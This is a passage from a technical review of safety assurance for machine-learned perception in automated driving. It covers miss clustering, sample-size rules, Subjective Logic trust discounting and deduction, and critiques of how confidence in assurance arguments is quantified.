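The pedestrian detector contract in the first section limited consecutive misses, which recall does not measure. Suppose the guarantee is that the detector never misses a person in five images in a row, and its recall is 0.98 per image. If misses are independent, the probability of missing a person in five given images is 0.02⁵, or 3.2 in a billion. If misses always come together, so that the detector misses a person in all five images or in none, the probability is 0.02, or one in 50. It cannot be higher, because missing all five includes missing the first. The same recall therefore allows failure probabilities that differ by a factor of about six million.

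Real detectors fall somewhere in between. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, describe misses with a two-state Markov chain, a model in which the chance of missing an object in the next image depends on whether the detector missed it in the current one. They used it to make objects disappear at random from the view of a simulated car, and varied the overall share of time an object was visible separately from the average length of each gap. Applying such a chain to the example shows how quickly the probability rises:

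| Average run of misses | Recall | Probability of missing all five images |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02 images (independent misses) | 0.98 | 3.2 in a billion |
| 2 images | 0.98 | 1 in 800 |
| 5 images | 0.98 | 1 in 122 |
| Misses always come together | 0.98 | 1 in 50 |

Most of the increase comes from the first step. A detector whose misses last two images on average is about 390,000 times as likely to break the guarantee as one with independent misses. The simplest remedy is to measure the guarantee directly by counting how many sequences of five images contain five misses. Developers who instead infer it from recall also need evidence about how misses cluster.

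Runs of misses matter because most driving systems track objects from one image to the next. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a case in which the tracker loses a stationary car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If recall were 0.98 and misses were independent, the probability of 14 in a row would be about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁴. That figure is not credible, because one parked vehicle with unusual paintwork could cause 14 misses in half a second.

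Salay and colleagues use what they call a linking expression, a formula that limits the probability of a dangerous sequence of errors in terms of the error rate for single images. Their example is a car waiting to turn left, which may misjudge the speed of an oncoming vehicle if it gets the vehicle's position wrong several times. They treat position errors caused by rain or snow as independent, so they multiply the single-image rates. A reflective surface on the oncoming vehicle causes the same problem in every image, so multiplying would be wrong. The formula therefore has to change with the cause of the errors. The independence assumption is questionable even for rain, since a drop that stays on the lens will affect many images.

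Some safety analysts replace general metrics with ones that count only hazardous errors, such as failing to detect a vehicle within 20 metres. To estimate a crash rate from such a metric, they multiply three probabilities: that the dangerous scenario occurs, that the sequence of errors occurs in that scenario, and that a crash follows. Developers who can't estimate the last probability can set it to one, which overstates the risk.

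Pai works in the opposite direction, from a system target to a required recall. The system warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign, and it may fail to recognise a sign in no more than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. It has time to take 12 images and confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six. Failure therefore takes seven or more misses. If m is the probability of a miss in each image and misses are independent, the probability of failure is:

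Σ C(12, k) mᵏ (1 − m)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12

C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. The result equals the target when m is about 0.124. Pai rounds this down to 0.1 to leave some margin, and so requires a recall of at least 0.9. With m at 0.1, the failure probability is about 0.5 in 10,000.

Pai acknowledges that consecutive images are not independent, but argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting the requirement if developers verify the system on realistic sequences. Much depends on what they verify, because a detector with higher recall can fail more often. A detector that finds nine signs out of ten in all 12 images, and the tenth sign in none, has a recall of 0.9 but fails on one approach in ten, which is 500 times the target. A detector that finds every sign in exactly six of the 12 images never fails, although its recall is only 0.5. Pai's list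 of requirements also limits the failure rate per taxi operation, which would distinguish these two detectors.

### Evidence along the causal chain

Counting failures directly would show whether a guarantee holds if developers could run enough representative tests. They usually can't when the tolerable failure rate is very low, so Burton also looks for evidence in how failures arise. In the chain described in the first section, a triggering condition exposes a weakness in the model, and post-processing fails to correct the wrong output. This chain adapts a standard account of dependability, in which a fault causes an erroneous state that then causes a failure.

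Each of Burton's four categories of evidence addresses a different part of this chain:

| Category | What it addresses | Example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement of the failure rate | Broken contracts | Share of test sequences with too many consecutive misses |
| Evaluation of weaknesses | The trained model | Recall for people whose legs are hidden; sensitivity to sensor noise |
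| Operation-time measures | Wrong outputs, before they cause a failure | Comparison with radar |
| Design-time measures | Causes of weaknesses | A better balance of cases in the training data |

The categories of evidence support one another. A failure rate from a test set is more convincing if the developers know what causes the failures and have checked that the test set includes those causes. Evidence about design is the least direct, because a balanced training set does not guarantee a good detector. Burton expects developers to measure the model again after a design change to check its effect.

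Some errors have remedies only at certain stages. In Burton's example analysis, developers can correct overconfident scores by rescaling them after training, but the analysis lists no measure for use during operation against the resulting misclassifications. For false alarms caused by conditions drifting away from the training data, the only measure it lists is a check during operation that recognises unfamiliar inputs.

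### Diagnostic coverage

Burton includes operation-time measures in the inductive step through diagnostic coverage, the share of a given class of errors that these measures detect. For each error class k, the evidence must then show that OTₖ(Sₖ, M) ≥ DCₖ as well as Eₖ(Sₖ, M) ≥ VTₖ, where OTₖ is the measured coverage and DCₖ is the required coverage.

If a model misses 2 per cent of pedestrians and a radar check catches 95 per cent of those misses, 0.1 per cent of pedestrians remain undetected. A model that misses more can meet the same overall target if the check catches a larger share of its errors, but how far this works depends on the type of error. A false alarm is often easy to detect, for example when a supposed pedestrian suddenly appears and vanishes, while a miss may leave nothing to check. Developers can therefore tune the model to miss fewer people, accept more false alarms, and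 then filter many of those out.

Coverage, the share of a model's errors that another sensor catches, is easy to overestimate because both may miss the same people. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* notes that in systems with two redundant channels, a "hard" demand is likely to make both fail. A radar that finds 95 per cent of all pedestrians might find only 60 per cent of those the camera misses, such as children partly hidden by parked cars. If the camera misses 2 per cent of pedestrians, the two sensors together would miss 0.8 per cent instead of 0.1. To measure coverage, developers need a large collection of the model's own errors, which is hard to assemble when the model makes few. Detecting an error also helps only if the system can respond safely, for example by slowing down.

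### Kläs and colleagues' decomposition

Burton's formula shows which pieces of evidence an argument needs but not how to combine them into one number. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, do the arithmetic for a component that recognises stop signs on public roads in Germany. It fails dangerously if it misses a stop sign and gives no warning that it may be wrong. The probability of this must not exceed 0.002. They build up the calculation in stages, which together amount to:

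P(dangerous failure) ≤ (t + l)(1 − q − d) + q(1 − e)

Here t is the failure probability from testing, l is the share of wrong labels in the test data, and q is the probability that the car is outside the intended scope. The share of failures that the component detects during operation is d, and the share of out-of-scope use that it detects is e. (Strictly, 1 − q − d should be (1 − q)(1 − d), but the difference is negligible here.) The table gives the highest value of t that still meets the target as each factor enters the calculation:

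| Factors included | Highest t with perfect labels | Highest t with 0.1% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Out-of-scope use, q = 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Detection of failures, d = 0.30 | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Detection of out-of-scope use, e = 0.495 | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

Out-of-scope use includes driving into France or encountering a new design of stop sign. Nobody can test everything outside the scope, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails there. In Burton's probabilistic contract, by contrast, an input that violates the assumptions drops out of the calculation. Counting such inputs as failures makes the contract harder to satisfy, but it prevents developers from improving the result merely by narrowing the assumptions.

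The value of q depends partly on expert judgement, and it limits what can be guaranteed. If q were 0.002 and nothing detected out-of-scope use, even a component that never failed a test could at best just meet the target. Because q also grows as signs and streets change, an argument that is sound when the car goes on sale may not remain sound.

Kläs and colleagues are cautious about how much they rely on detection. In their example, the component flags 85 of about 200 failures, or 42 per cent, but they use only 30 per cent to allow for sampling error. For out-of-scope use, they include a satellite check of the car's location, which they assume catches 99 per cent of the half of cases that occur abroad. They recommend more advanced methods that look for unfamiliar inputs, but leave them out of the calculation because measuring them would require a representative sample of everything outside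 the scope, and none exists.

Flawed labels have the largest effect in the example. Kläs and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that every wrong label hides a dangerous failure that the test counted as a success. With perfect labels and 100,000 test images, the component must miss fewer than 149 stop signs to meet the target with 99.99 per cent confidence. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, it must miss fewer than 64. If a component is close to the limit, rechecking the labels may be cheaper than improving the detector.

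The calculation also requires that the developers did not train on the test images and that those images represent actual use. Kläs and colleagues list both conditions but quantify only wrong labels. If most of the test images show stop signs in daylight, t will be too low for the same reason as in the day and night example, and no term in the formula corrects for this. The target also applies to single images, while a car's camera photographs the same sign many times as the car approaches a junction. Converting 0.002 per image into the probability of driving past a stop sign requires a linking expression like those of Salay and colleagues, and the component may miss the same sign in every image if a branch covers half of it.

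## What test results establish about a guarantee

A poor detector can do well on a limited number of test cases by luck, so a guarantee needs a minimum amount of testing to account for this sampling error.

Consider a component that fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. It completes all of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, developers must choose n so large that a component failing at rate p would get through at most one time in 20:

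(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

An acceptance criterion of 0.9999 allows one failure in 10,000 trials. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a component meets this criterion takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Kläs and colleagues asked for 99.99 per cent confidence in their stop-sign example, which would raise the number to about 92,000 for the same criterion.

The rule also works for distances. If a car may have at most one collision in 3.85 million kilometres, it has to drive three times that far, or about 11.6 million kilometres, without any. A collision during the test does not prove that the car misses the target, but it makes the test longer:

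| Collisions during the test | Distance needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.6 million km |
| 1 | 18.3 million km |
| 2 | 24.2 million km |
| 10 | 65.3 million km |

A car that is safer than the target can easily fail the shortest test, which allows no collisions. A car twice as safe as the target would average 1.5 collisions in 11.6 million kilometres and would finish without one only 22 per cent of the time. A car ten times as safe would fail about one time in four.

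This kind of test is impractical for very low failure rates. The lane-centring system that Shahbeigi and colleagues studied is allowed to fail at most once in 100 million hours, and demonstrating this would take 300 million hours of driving without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 cars running day and night would need 34 years. If the developers retrained the network during that time, they would have a different component and could not simply count the earlier hours towards its test. Cars already in service can supply further trials.

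### Turning counts into opinions

Most tests of learned components do contain failures, and developers then want a range of plausible failure rates. One way to express the range is a subjective opinion, the basic unit of Subjective Logic, a formalism that Audun Jøsang developed for reasoning with incomplete evidence. An opinion about a claim consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1, and a base rate a, the probability of the claim in the absence of evidence. For r successes and s failures, the formulas for b, d and u share one denominator, K = r + s + W:

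b = r/K, d = s/K and u = W/K

W is a prior weight that controls how quickly uncertainty falls as evidence accumulates. Researchers usually set W to 2 and a to 0.5, which amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts. The best single estimate of the success rate is b + au. With no evidence, u is 1 and the estimate is 0.5.

Each opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each success rate between 0 and 1 is. With the usual settings, its two parameters are r + 1 and s + 1. A 95 per cent interval leaves out 2.5 per cent of the area under the curve at each end. Three tests with the same recall of 97.9 per cent show how the amount of data matters:

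| Found | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 of 48 | 0.940 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.891 to 0.995 |
| 470 of 480 | 0.975 | 0.021 | 0.004 | 0.962 to 0.989 |
| 4,700 of 4,800 | 0.979 | 0.021 | 0.0004 | 0.975 to 0.983 |

For a single test, ordinary Bayesian statistics produces the same curve, so using an opinion adds nothing. If the test has no failures, the curve gives almost exactly the same result as the 3/p rule. Opinions become useful when developers want to combine several tests or account for doubts about a test's quality.

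Combining tests can reduce uncertainty, but only if they provide separate information. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) treats two opinions as independent if their evidence does not overlap. It combines independent opinions by cumulative fusion, which in effect adds the counts. A second test that also found 470 of 480 signs would then halve the uncertainty from 0.004 to 0.002. If the second test used slightly altered copies of the first 480 images, it would provide much less new information. For dependent evidence, the paper uses averaging fusion, which would leave the uncertainty at 0.004.

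Doubts about the quality of a dataset increase the uncertainty. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, apply the formulas to a detector that found 2,334 traffic cones and missed 106. The uncertainty is only 0.0008 because the sample is large. They considered this too low, since they did not know enough about the dataset's quality, and raised it by hand. The size of such an adjustment depends on someone's judgement, whereas Herd and Burton had tried to calculate it from other measurements.

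### 470 of 480 construction signs

Herd and Burton studied a network that recognises traffic signs for a car that drives itself on motorways. The car must notice construction signs so that it can hand control back to the driver. They trained the network on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of more than 50,000 images in 43 classes. The network recognised 470 of the 480 test images of construction signs.

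This is the middle row of the table above. Herd and Burton give a wider interval, 0.956 to 0.991, and call it a 95 per cent interval, but it is the 99 per cent interval for these counts. They suggest that a cautious developer should use the lower end, 95.6 per cent, instead of the measured 98 per cent.

Both intervals assume that the 480 images are independent trials. They are not, because the benchmark contains 30 images of each physical sign, taken as a car drove towards it, so the images show only 16 signs. If the ten misses were spread over ten signs, the network recognised each of those signs in the other 29 images. If all ten were of the same sign, the network failed on a third of that sign's images, perhaps because of a sticker or a shadow. The car's safety depends on how many signs the network fails to recognise in time, and 16 signs are weak evidence about that. Even if the network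 recognised all 16 in time, developers could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it would fail on fewer than about 17 per cent of signs.

Herd and Burton looked for doubt elsewhere, in the network's calibration and in the coverage of the dataset. They used trust discounting, an operation designed for chains of testimony. If Bob only partly trusts Alice, he should hold her opinions with more uncertainty than she does. Here the recall measurement plays Alice's part, and the secondary measurement determines how far to trust it. If t is the belief component of the opinion about the secondary measurement, the discounted opinion about recall is:

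b′ = t × b

d′ = t × d

u′ = 1 − t + t × u

Belief and disbelief shrink in proportion, and everything they lose becomes uncertainty.

The measure of calibration is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the network's score for a class and the right answer, which is 1 if the image belongs to that class and 0 if it does not. The squared errors for the 480 construction signs add up to 2.148. Herd and Burton's formulas divide this sum by 482 to get the disbelief, 0.0045, and divide W by 482 to get the uncertainty, which should be 2/482, or 0.0041. They print 0.0002. Dividing by the whole test set of 12,629 images would give that figure, so they may have used the wrong total. The correction changes the discounted opinion:

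| Opinion | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration, as printed | 0.995 | 0.004 | 0.0002 | – |
| Calibration, recomputed | 0.991 | 0.004 | 0.004 | – |
| Discounted recall, as printed | 0.971 | 0.021 | 0.01 | 0.940 to 0.994 |
| Discounted recall, recomputed | 0.967 | 0.021 | 0.013 | 0.943 to 0.992 |

The printed interval in the third row is again a 99 per cent interval, while the recomputed one is a true 95 per cent interval. One mistake made the uncertainty too small and the other made the interval too wide, so they nearly cancel out, and Herd and Burton's cautious estimate of 94 per cent still holds after both are corrected. The mix-up of intervals probably also explains why *Machine Learning Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*, from Fraunhofer IKS, the institute where they worked, gives about 95 per cent after calibration for the same example.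 That figure is the lower end of the 95 per cent interval if the error in the uncertainty is left in.

### Whether calibration bears on recall

Poor calibration cannot make the counts of hits and misses wrong as long as the rule that turns scores into decisions stays the same. Herd and Burton justify this discount by arguing that poor calibration can cause misclassifications, which lead to incorrect counts. But when a network misclassifies a construction sign, the test correctly records a miss. Wrong labels can make the counts incorrect.

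In an extreme case, a network could recognise all 480 signs but give the correct class a score of only 0.6 each time. It would be badly calibrated, because its scores imply that it is right 60 per cent of the time when it is always right. Each image would add a squared error of 0.16, and discounting would then leave an opinion with as much uncertainty as a test of ten images. Yet the low scores give no reason to doubt that the network recognised all 480 signs.

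Misses also raise the Brier score, so they count twice, first in the recall and then in the discount. A network that picks the class with the highest score can give the correct class at most 0.5 when it gets an image wrong, so each miss adds at least 0.25 to the sum of squared errors. Ten misses should therefore add at least 2.5, more than the total of 2.148 that Herd and Burton report for all 480 images. They may have calculated the score differently from their formula.

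Calibration matters if another component uses the scores, or if developers later change the threshold at which the network reports a sign. The same threshold can also give different results in new conditions, as Patel and Jung's results in rain suggest. These are reasons to write and test a separate guarantee for calibration, but not to widen the interval around a recall that developers have already measured at a fixed threshold.

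### Missing conditions in the test data

Doubts about coverage are better founded, because a test gives little evidence about conditions it leaves out. Herd and Burton describe the operational design domain by seven dimensions, such as time of day, rain and road surface condition. Their example allows 960 full combinations of values. Since few datasets could include all of them, testers often check combinations of only a few dimensions at a time. Taking two dimensions at a time gives 167 possible pairs of values, such as night with an icy road. Coverage is the share of the chosen combinations that appear in the data.

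They did not measure the coverage of the traffic sign data, so they tried a range of values to see how sensitive the result was to it. The lower end of the interval for recall stayed at 0.94 with coverage of 99.9 per cent or more, but fell to 0.91 at 99 per cent and to 0.70 at 90 per cent.

The steep fall is a consequence of the discounting formula. An opinion with uncertainty u carries the same weight as a test with 2/u − 2 cases. Since discounting makes u at least 1 − t, the weight can never exceed 2t/(1 − t), however many cases the developers test:

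| Belief in the secondary evidence, t | Most test cases the result can be worth |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1,998 |
| 0.99 | 198 |
| 0.9 | 18 |

The effect of a real gap in coverage depends on how often the missing conditions occur in use. If the missing tenth of the combinations made up a tenth of actual use, and the network failed in all of them, its recall would be about 0.88. If they made up only a thousandth of actual use, even total failure there would barely affect the average. Conversely, a dataset could cover 99 per cent of the combinations and lack the one that occurs most often. To judge the effect of a gap, developers need an operational profile, which gives these frequencies, because a count of combinations does not include them.

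Herd and Burton acknowledge that trust discounting measures "subjective trust", and that further studies must establish how well the resulting curves match the actual statistical uncertainty. Their recommendation to use a figure of at most 94 per cent is therefore cautious advice rather than a statistical bound on the network's recall.

### 39,800 passes and 1,000 labels

*Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (Burton, Herd and Zacchi, 2024) combines opinions about a component with opinions about the evidence for it, to judge how confidently developers can say that the component meets a safety requirement. Discounting a test result by the level of trust in its evidence limits the weight the result can carry, and this limit has a larger effect when the test is large. In an invented example, a component passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, or 99.5 per cent, against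 a target of 98 per cent, and a check of 1,000 labels finds 997 correct. If the developers discount the test result by their opinion about the labels, the lower end of the 99 per cent interval falls to 97.7 per cent, which is below the target.

Sampling error contributes almost nothing to this. For 39,800 passes in 40,000 tests, the 95 per cent interval runs from 99.43 to 99.56 per cent, far above the target. The uncertainty in the test result is 2/40,002, or 0.00005. The opinion about the labels has a belief of 997/1,002, so discounting the test result by that opinion adds uncertainty of 0.005, about 100 times as much. After discounting, the 40,000 tests leave as much uncertainty as about 395 undiscounted tests would.

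Applying trust discounting to these two counts shows what would and would not help:

| Evidence | Lower end of 95% interval | Lower end of 99% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 tests, labels assumed perfect | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| 40,000 tests, 997 of 1,000 labels correct | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| Unlimited tests with the same pass rate, 997 of 1,000 labels correct | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| 40,000 tests, 9,970 of 10,000 labels correct | 98.6% | 98.2% |

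More tests would make no visible difference to the lower bound, but checking another 9,000 labels would raise it above the target even with the stricter interval. With only 1,000 checked labels, the verdict depends on which interval the developers choose. They should therefore choose it before they see the results, so that they can't pick the one that lets the component pass.

Directly calculating how many failures wrong labels could hide gives a more favourable answer. If every wrong label hides a failure, as Kläs and colleagues assumed for the worst case, 3 wrong labels in 1,000 would hide 120 failures in 40,000 tests. With the 200 known failures, that gives a pass rate of 99.2 per cent. The check covered only 1,000 labels, so the true error rate could be higher. If it were 1 per cent, a random check of 1,000 labels would find three or fewer errors only about one time in 100. Even at that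 rate, 400 hidden failures would bring the total to 600 and the pass rate to 98.5 per cent.

The component therefore meets the target even under the worst assumption about its labels. Discounting puts that result in doubt because it lets a small doubt about the labels reduce the weight of all the evidence. Three wrong labels in 1,000 can invalidate only three results in 1,000, but the formula removes 99 per cent of the weight of the whole test.

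Where developers know how a flaw would distort the result, as they do with wrong labels, a worst-case count is easier to defend than discounting, and they can check it by relabelling more images. Discounting may still be useful for vaguer doubts, such as whether the people who collected the data understood the task, but the value of t is then itself a judgement. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, use deduction instead, which also accounts for what follows if a supporting claim is false.

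### Counter-evidence from inside a network

All these calculations start from a count of successes and failures, which can hide a weakness that affects only some kinds of input. In 2019, Burton and colleagues examined what developers would have to argue before relying on such a count: that the test set can expose the faults that matter, that it represents the conditions of use, and that a good score accompanies a low failure rate in use, even where nobody yet knows what causes the failures.

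They judged that ordinary test sets only partly support these claims. A failure on a realistic test image reveals a real weakness in the model. But test images are likely to share the biases of the training images, and may omit rare, critical cases even when they represent common conditions well.

The feature-map experiment with masked pedestrians was meant to find a weakness that an overall score would hide. It was meant to challenge the argument for a detector's safety, particularly the claim that testing on a mixture of fully and partly visible people is enough. An internal signal counted as active if its average over the lower half of the box around a person was higher than its average over the whole image. Testing only the detector's output would show whether it found each person but not which features it relied on.

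Burton and colleagues chose the ten signals in this experiment because they responded to the lower body, so the signals were bound to weaken when the lower body was masked. A detector with ten signals for legs could have just as many for heads and shoulders, and so still find people whose legs are hidden behind parked cars. The experiment also masked only people the detector had already found, which excludes anyone it missed. The safety argument requires the detector's recall before and after masking, but Burton and colleagues report only the activity of the signals.

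This kind of finding is hard to express as an opinion because the formulas use counts of the guarantee's successes and failures, and a drop in a signal's activity is neither. Herd and Burton describe evidence about a network's inner workings as a particularly difficult problem for their method. Developers could choose a value of t to reflect their unease about legs, but they would have no basis in the data for that choice.

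Developers would do better to use the finding to design the next test. They could collect images of people whose legs are hidden by cars, walls and pushchairs, and count how many the detector finds. Real obstacles are better than masks, because a detector might fail on a masked image only because its training images contained no masks. The sample-size rule then applies to this group alone. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the detector finds at least 95 per cent of people with hidden legs, developers need 59 independent sightings without a miss, or 93 with one. Sightings of fully visible people don't count towards this sample, and each further weakness that developers suspect needs its own.

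## Calculating confidence when the assumptions may fail

Test results support a guarantee only under the contract's assumptions, so if a contract assumes daylight, its guarantee doesn't apply at night. To estimate the safety of the whole system, engineers also need to know how likely the assumptions are to hold and what happens when they fail. In *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, Herd and colleagues combine these into one number by treating the contract as a deduction, with the assumptions as its premise and the guarantees as its conclusion.

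### Sufficiency and resilience

The deduction rests on two claims. The sufficiency claim is that the component meets its guarantees when the assumptions hold. The resilience claim is that the system still meets its safety requirements even when the assumptions fail.

The example is again a recogniser of construction signs, which a self-driving car needs in order to hand control back to the driver. The contract assumes that the camera works correctly, with normal image noise, in the weather the specification allows. The sufficiency claim is that the recogniser classifies every image of a construction sign correctly. The resilience claim is that measures active during operation detect when an assumption is violated and switch the function off. Evidence for resilience would come from different tests, such as covering the lens with dirt and checking whether the car detects it.

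Both claims need to be changed before a calculation can combine them. The resilience claim can be true while the guarantee fails, because a recogniser that is switched off misses every construction sign. The claims would fit together if both concerned an outcome for the whole car, such as never driving itself into a construction site. The sufficiency claim is also too strong, since one misclassified image disproves it. A test can only support an estimate of how likely the recogniser is to classify the next image correctly.

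Herd and colleagues use the two claims to represent the four kinds of scenario in ISO 21448:

| | Guarantees met | Guarantees violated |
|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions hold** | Known safe | Known unsafe |
| **Assumptions fail** | Unknown safe | Unknown unsafe |

This mapping is loose, because whether an assumption holds is separate from whether developers know about a danger. Heavy snow may violate the weather assumption, but developers know it occurs. A sticker on a sign could be a triggering condition nobody has thought of, even when the camera and weather are as assumed. A monitor that checks only the assumptions would not protect the car from the sticker.

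### The deduction operator

In ordinary probability, the calculation is the law of total probability:

P(G) = P(A) × P(G | A) + P(not A) × P(G | not A)

A means that the assumptions hold and G that the guarantees are met. P(G | A) is the probability behind the sufficiency claim, and P(G | not A) is the one behind the resilience claim. Herd and colleagues replace each probability with a subjective opinion, which separates belief and disbelief from uncertainty, and combine the opinions with an operator called conditional deduction:

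ω(G) = ω(A) ⊚ (ω(G | A), ω(G | not A))

For the inputs in this example, the operator's full formula reduces to a weighted average. The belief in the top-level claim is P(A) times the belief in sufficiency plus P(not A) times the belief in resilience. Disbelief and uncertainty are calculated the same way.

The sufficiency opinion comes from a test with 500 hits and 10 misses. With the usual prior weight of 2, the opinion has a belief of 500/512, a disbelief of 10/512 and an uncertainty of 2/512. Herd and colleagues have no measurements for the assumptions, so they judge these "very likely true with high confidence". They convert this phrase into numbers with a method that Jøsang's *Reasoning Under Uncertainty with Subjective Logic* (2016) illustrates as a grid of nine grades of likelihood and five of confidence. For resilience, they assume no evidence, which gives an uncertainty of 1.

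| Claim | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected value | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.977 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.979 | 0.964 |
| Resilience | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Assumptions hold | 0.874 | 0.051 | 0.075 | 0.911 | 0.78 |
| Top-level claim | 0.890 | 0.018 | 0.092 | 0.98 | 0.896 |

The last row contains a surprise. The expected value of the top-level claim is 0.98, slightly higher than the 0.979 for sufficiency alone. Doubts about the assumptions, combined with complete ignorance of what happens when they fail, should not make the system look as safe as it is when the assumptions are certain to hold. Putting the expected values from the table into the law of total probability gives a lower figure:

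0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5 = 0.936

### How the base rate hides missing evidence

The difference comes from the base rate, which determines how much of an opinion's uncertainty counts towards its expected value. The resilience opinion is all uncertainty, so its expected value equals its base rate. The table uses a base rate of 0.5, but the deduction operator uses a different one.

In a deduction with one premise and one conclusion, Jøsang's method gives both conditional opinions the same base rate, as Ivanovska, Jøsang and colleagues (2015), in *Subjective Networks*, explain. Jøsang's formula derives that shared base rate, a, from the two conditional opinions:

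a = ½ × (500/512 + a × 2/512) + ½ × a

The first bracket is the expected value for sufficiency, and the final a is the expected value for resilience. The halves come from a base rate of 0.5 for the assumptions, though any other base rate above zero gives the same answer. The solution is a = 500/510, or 0.980, which is the recall measured in the test. Substituting this value into the top-level opinion gives 0.890 + 0.980 × 0.092 = 0.98, the figure in the paper.

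The operator has therefore filled the gap in the evidence about resilience with a result obtained while the assumptions held. In effect, it treats a safeguard that may not exist as 98 per cent likely to work. The expected value then stays at 0.98 however unlikely the assumptions are. The interval does widen, but it also depends on the base rate:

| Probability that the assumptions hold | Base rate | Expected value | Lower end of 95% interval |
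|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 0.91 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.28 |

Herd and colleagues point out the large uncertainty in their result, and a developer who used their lower bound of 0.896 would be more cautious than one who used 0.98. But the lower bound is not a reliable safeguard either. In the third row, a lower bound of 0.79 is hard to justify, because the assumptions have no more than a 50% chance of holding and nobody knows what happens when they fail.

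Base rates are useful when they come from relevant data. *Abductive Reasoning with Uncertainty* (Jøsang, 2008) describes a medical test that detects 99.99 per cent of infections and gives a false alarm for 0.1 per cent of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has a 91 per cent chance of being infected if 1 per cent of the population has the disease, but a 9 per cent chance if 0.01 per cent has it. Doctors can get the infection rate from surveys. No comparable statistics exist for a safeguard that nobody has specified, and recall in good conditions is a poor substitute.

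In 2026, Herd and colleagues recommended a more cautious approach. When there is little evidence about whether a conclusion holds if its premise is false, they assign high disbelief to the conclusion in that case. Assigning full disbelief in the traffic-sign example lowers the expected value to 0.89. This is the same as assuming that the system always fails when its assumptions fail, as Kläs and colleagues did for stop signs outside the intended scope.

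A much simpler calculation gives the same answer. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) mentions a "sum of doubts" method, which adds the doubts about the individual claims. The doubt is 0.089 about the assumptions and 0.021 about sufficiency, so the total is 0.11 and the confidence is 0.89. This method needs no base rate for resilience, and its lower bound on confidence holds even if the two doubts are related. Until developers have evidence of resilience, it is probably the better way to calculate a single figure.

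The deduction can still help the developers decide what to investigate next. Of the 0.092 uncertainty in the top-level claim, 0.089 comes from resilience. Testing an unlimited number of sign images would remove less than 0.004, so they should work on the safeguards instead.

### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway (2016), two researchers at NASA, had already shown how easily this kind of calculation can hide a problem. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, they examined twelve techniques, including one based on Jøsang's opinions. They looked for cases in which each technique gave an implausible answer, and found them for nine. Two of the other three had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable for building a counterexample.

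One counterexample concerns a system with 21 hazards. The technique calculates how far the evidence supports the claim that the developers have dealt with all of them:

| Version of the argument | Calculated support |
|---|---|
| Good evidence for every hazard | 0.80 |
| Strongly negative evidence for one hazard | 0.77 |
| The same negative evidence, with 19 other hazards merged into one | 0.08 |

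In the second version, good evidence about other hazards masks a serious problem with one hazard, and the technique still rates the argument as acceptable. The third version describes the same system and evidence, but the analysts have grouped the hazards differently, and the technique rejects the argument.

Another technique calculated confidence in a system's safety partly from confidence that its developers had identified all the hazards. When Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence in the hazard identification from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90 to 86 per cent. In the deduction example, the expected value doesn't change at all when the assumptions become less likely.

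The 2026 method by Herd and colleagues can also hide missing evidence. In their example, two lines of evidence are meant to support the claim that a hazard is under control, but one is empty. Cumulative fusion gives the same result as using the other line alone, because the empty line adds no successes or failures. This is reasonable if the empty line was an optional extra. But if the developers had promised an independent check and never performed it, the calculated confidence would not reveal the omission.

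Graydon and Holloway object more broadly that nobody had shown that these techniques give trustworthy answers. Only two of the twelve had any empirical support beyond worked examples. One was supported by a survey of 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that it would make assessments more accurate. The other was tested in an experiment with 31 master's students. The technique's answers differed from the students' answers by about as much as the students' repeated answers varied. However, the researchers had also used the students' answers to set the technique's parameters, so the test was not independent.

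They also worried that numbers would give a false impression of precision. In the traffic-sign example, the belief of 0.874 in the assumptions looks like a measurement but comes from the phrase "very likely". Few of the papers explained how much confidence would be enough to put a system into service.

In their 2024 paper, Herd and colleagues accept that no formalism can guarantee the confidence it computes. They reply that developers must identify doubts about the evidence and include them in the argument. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't answer the objection about validation. Graydon and Holloway proposed checking whether different analysts reach similar results, whether equivalent arguments for the same system receive similar scores, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. The 2024 paper contains one illustrative example, the kind of support Graydon and Holloway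 had found inadequate.

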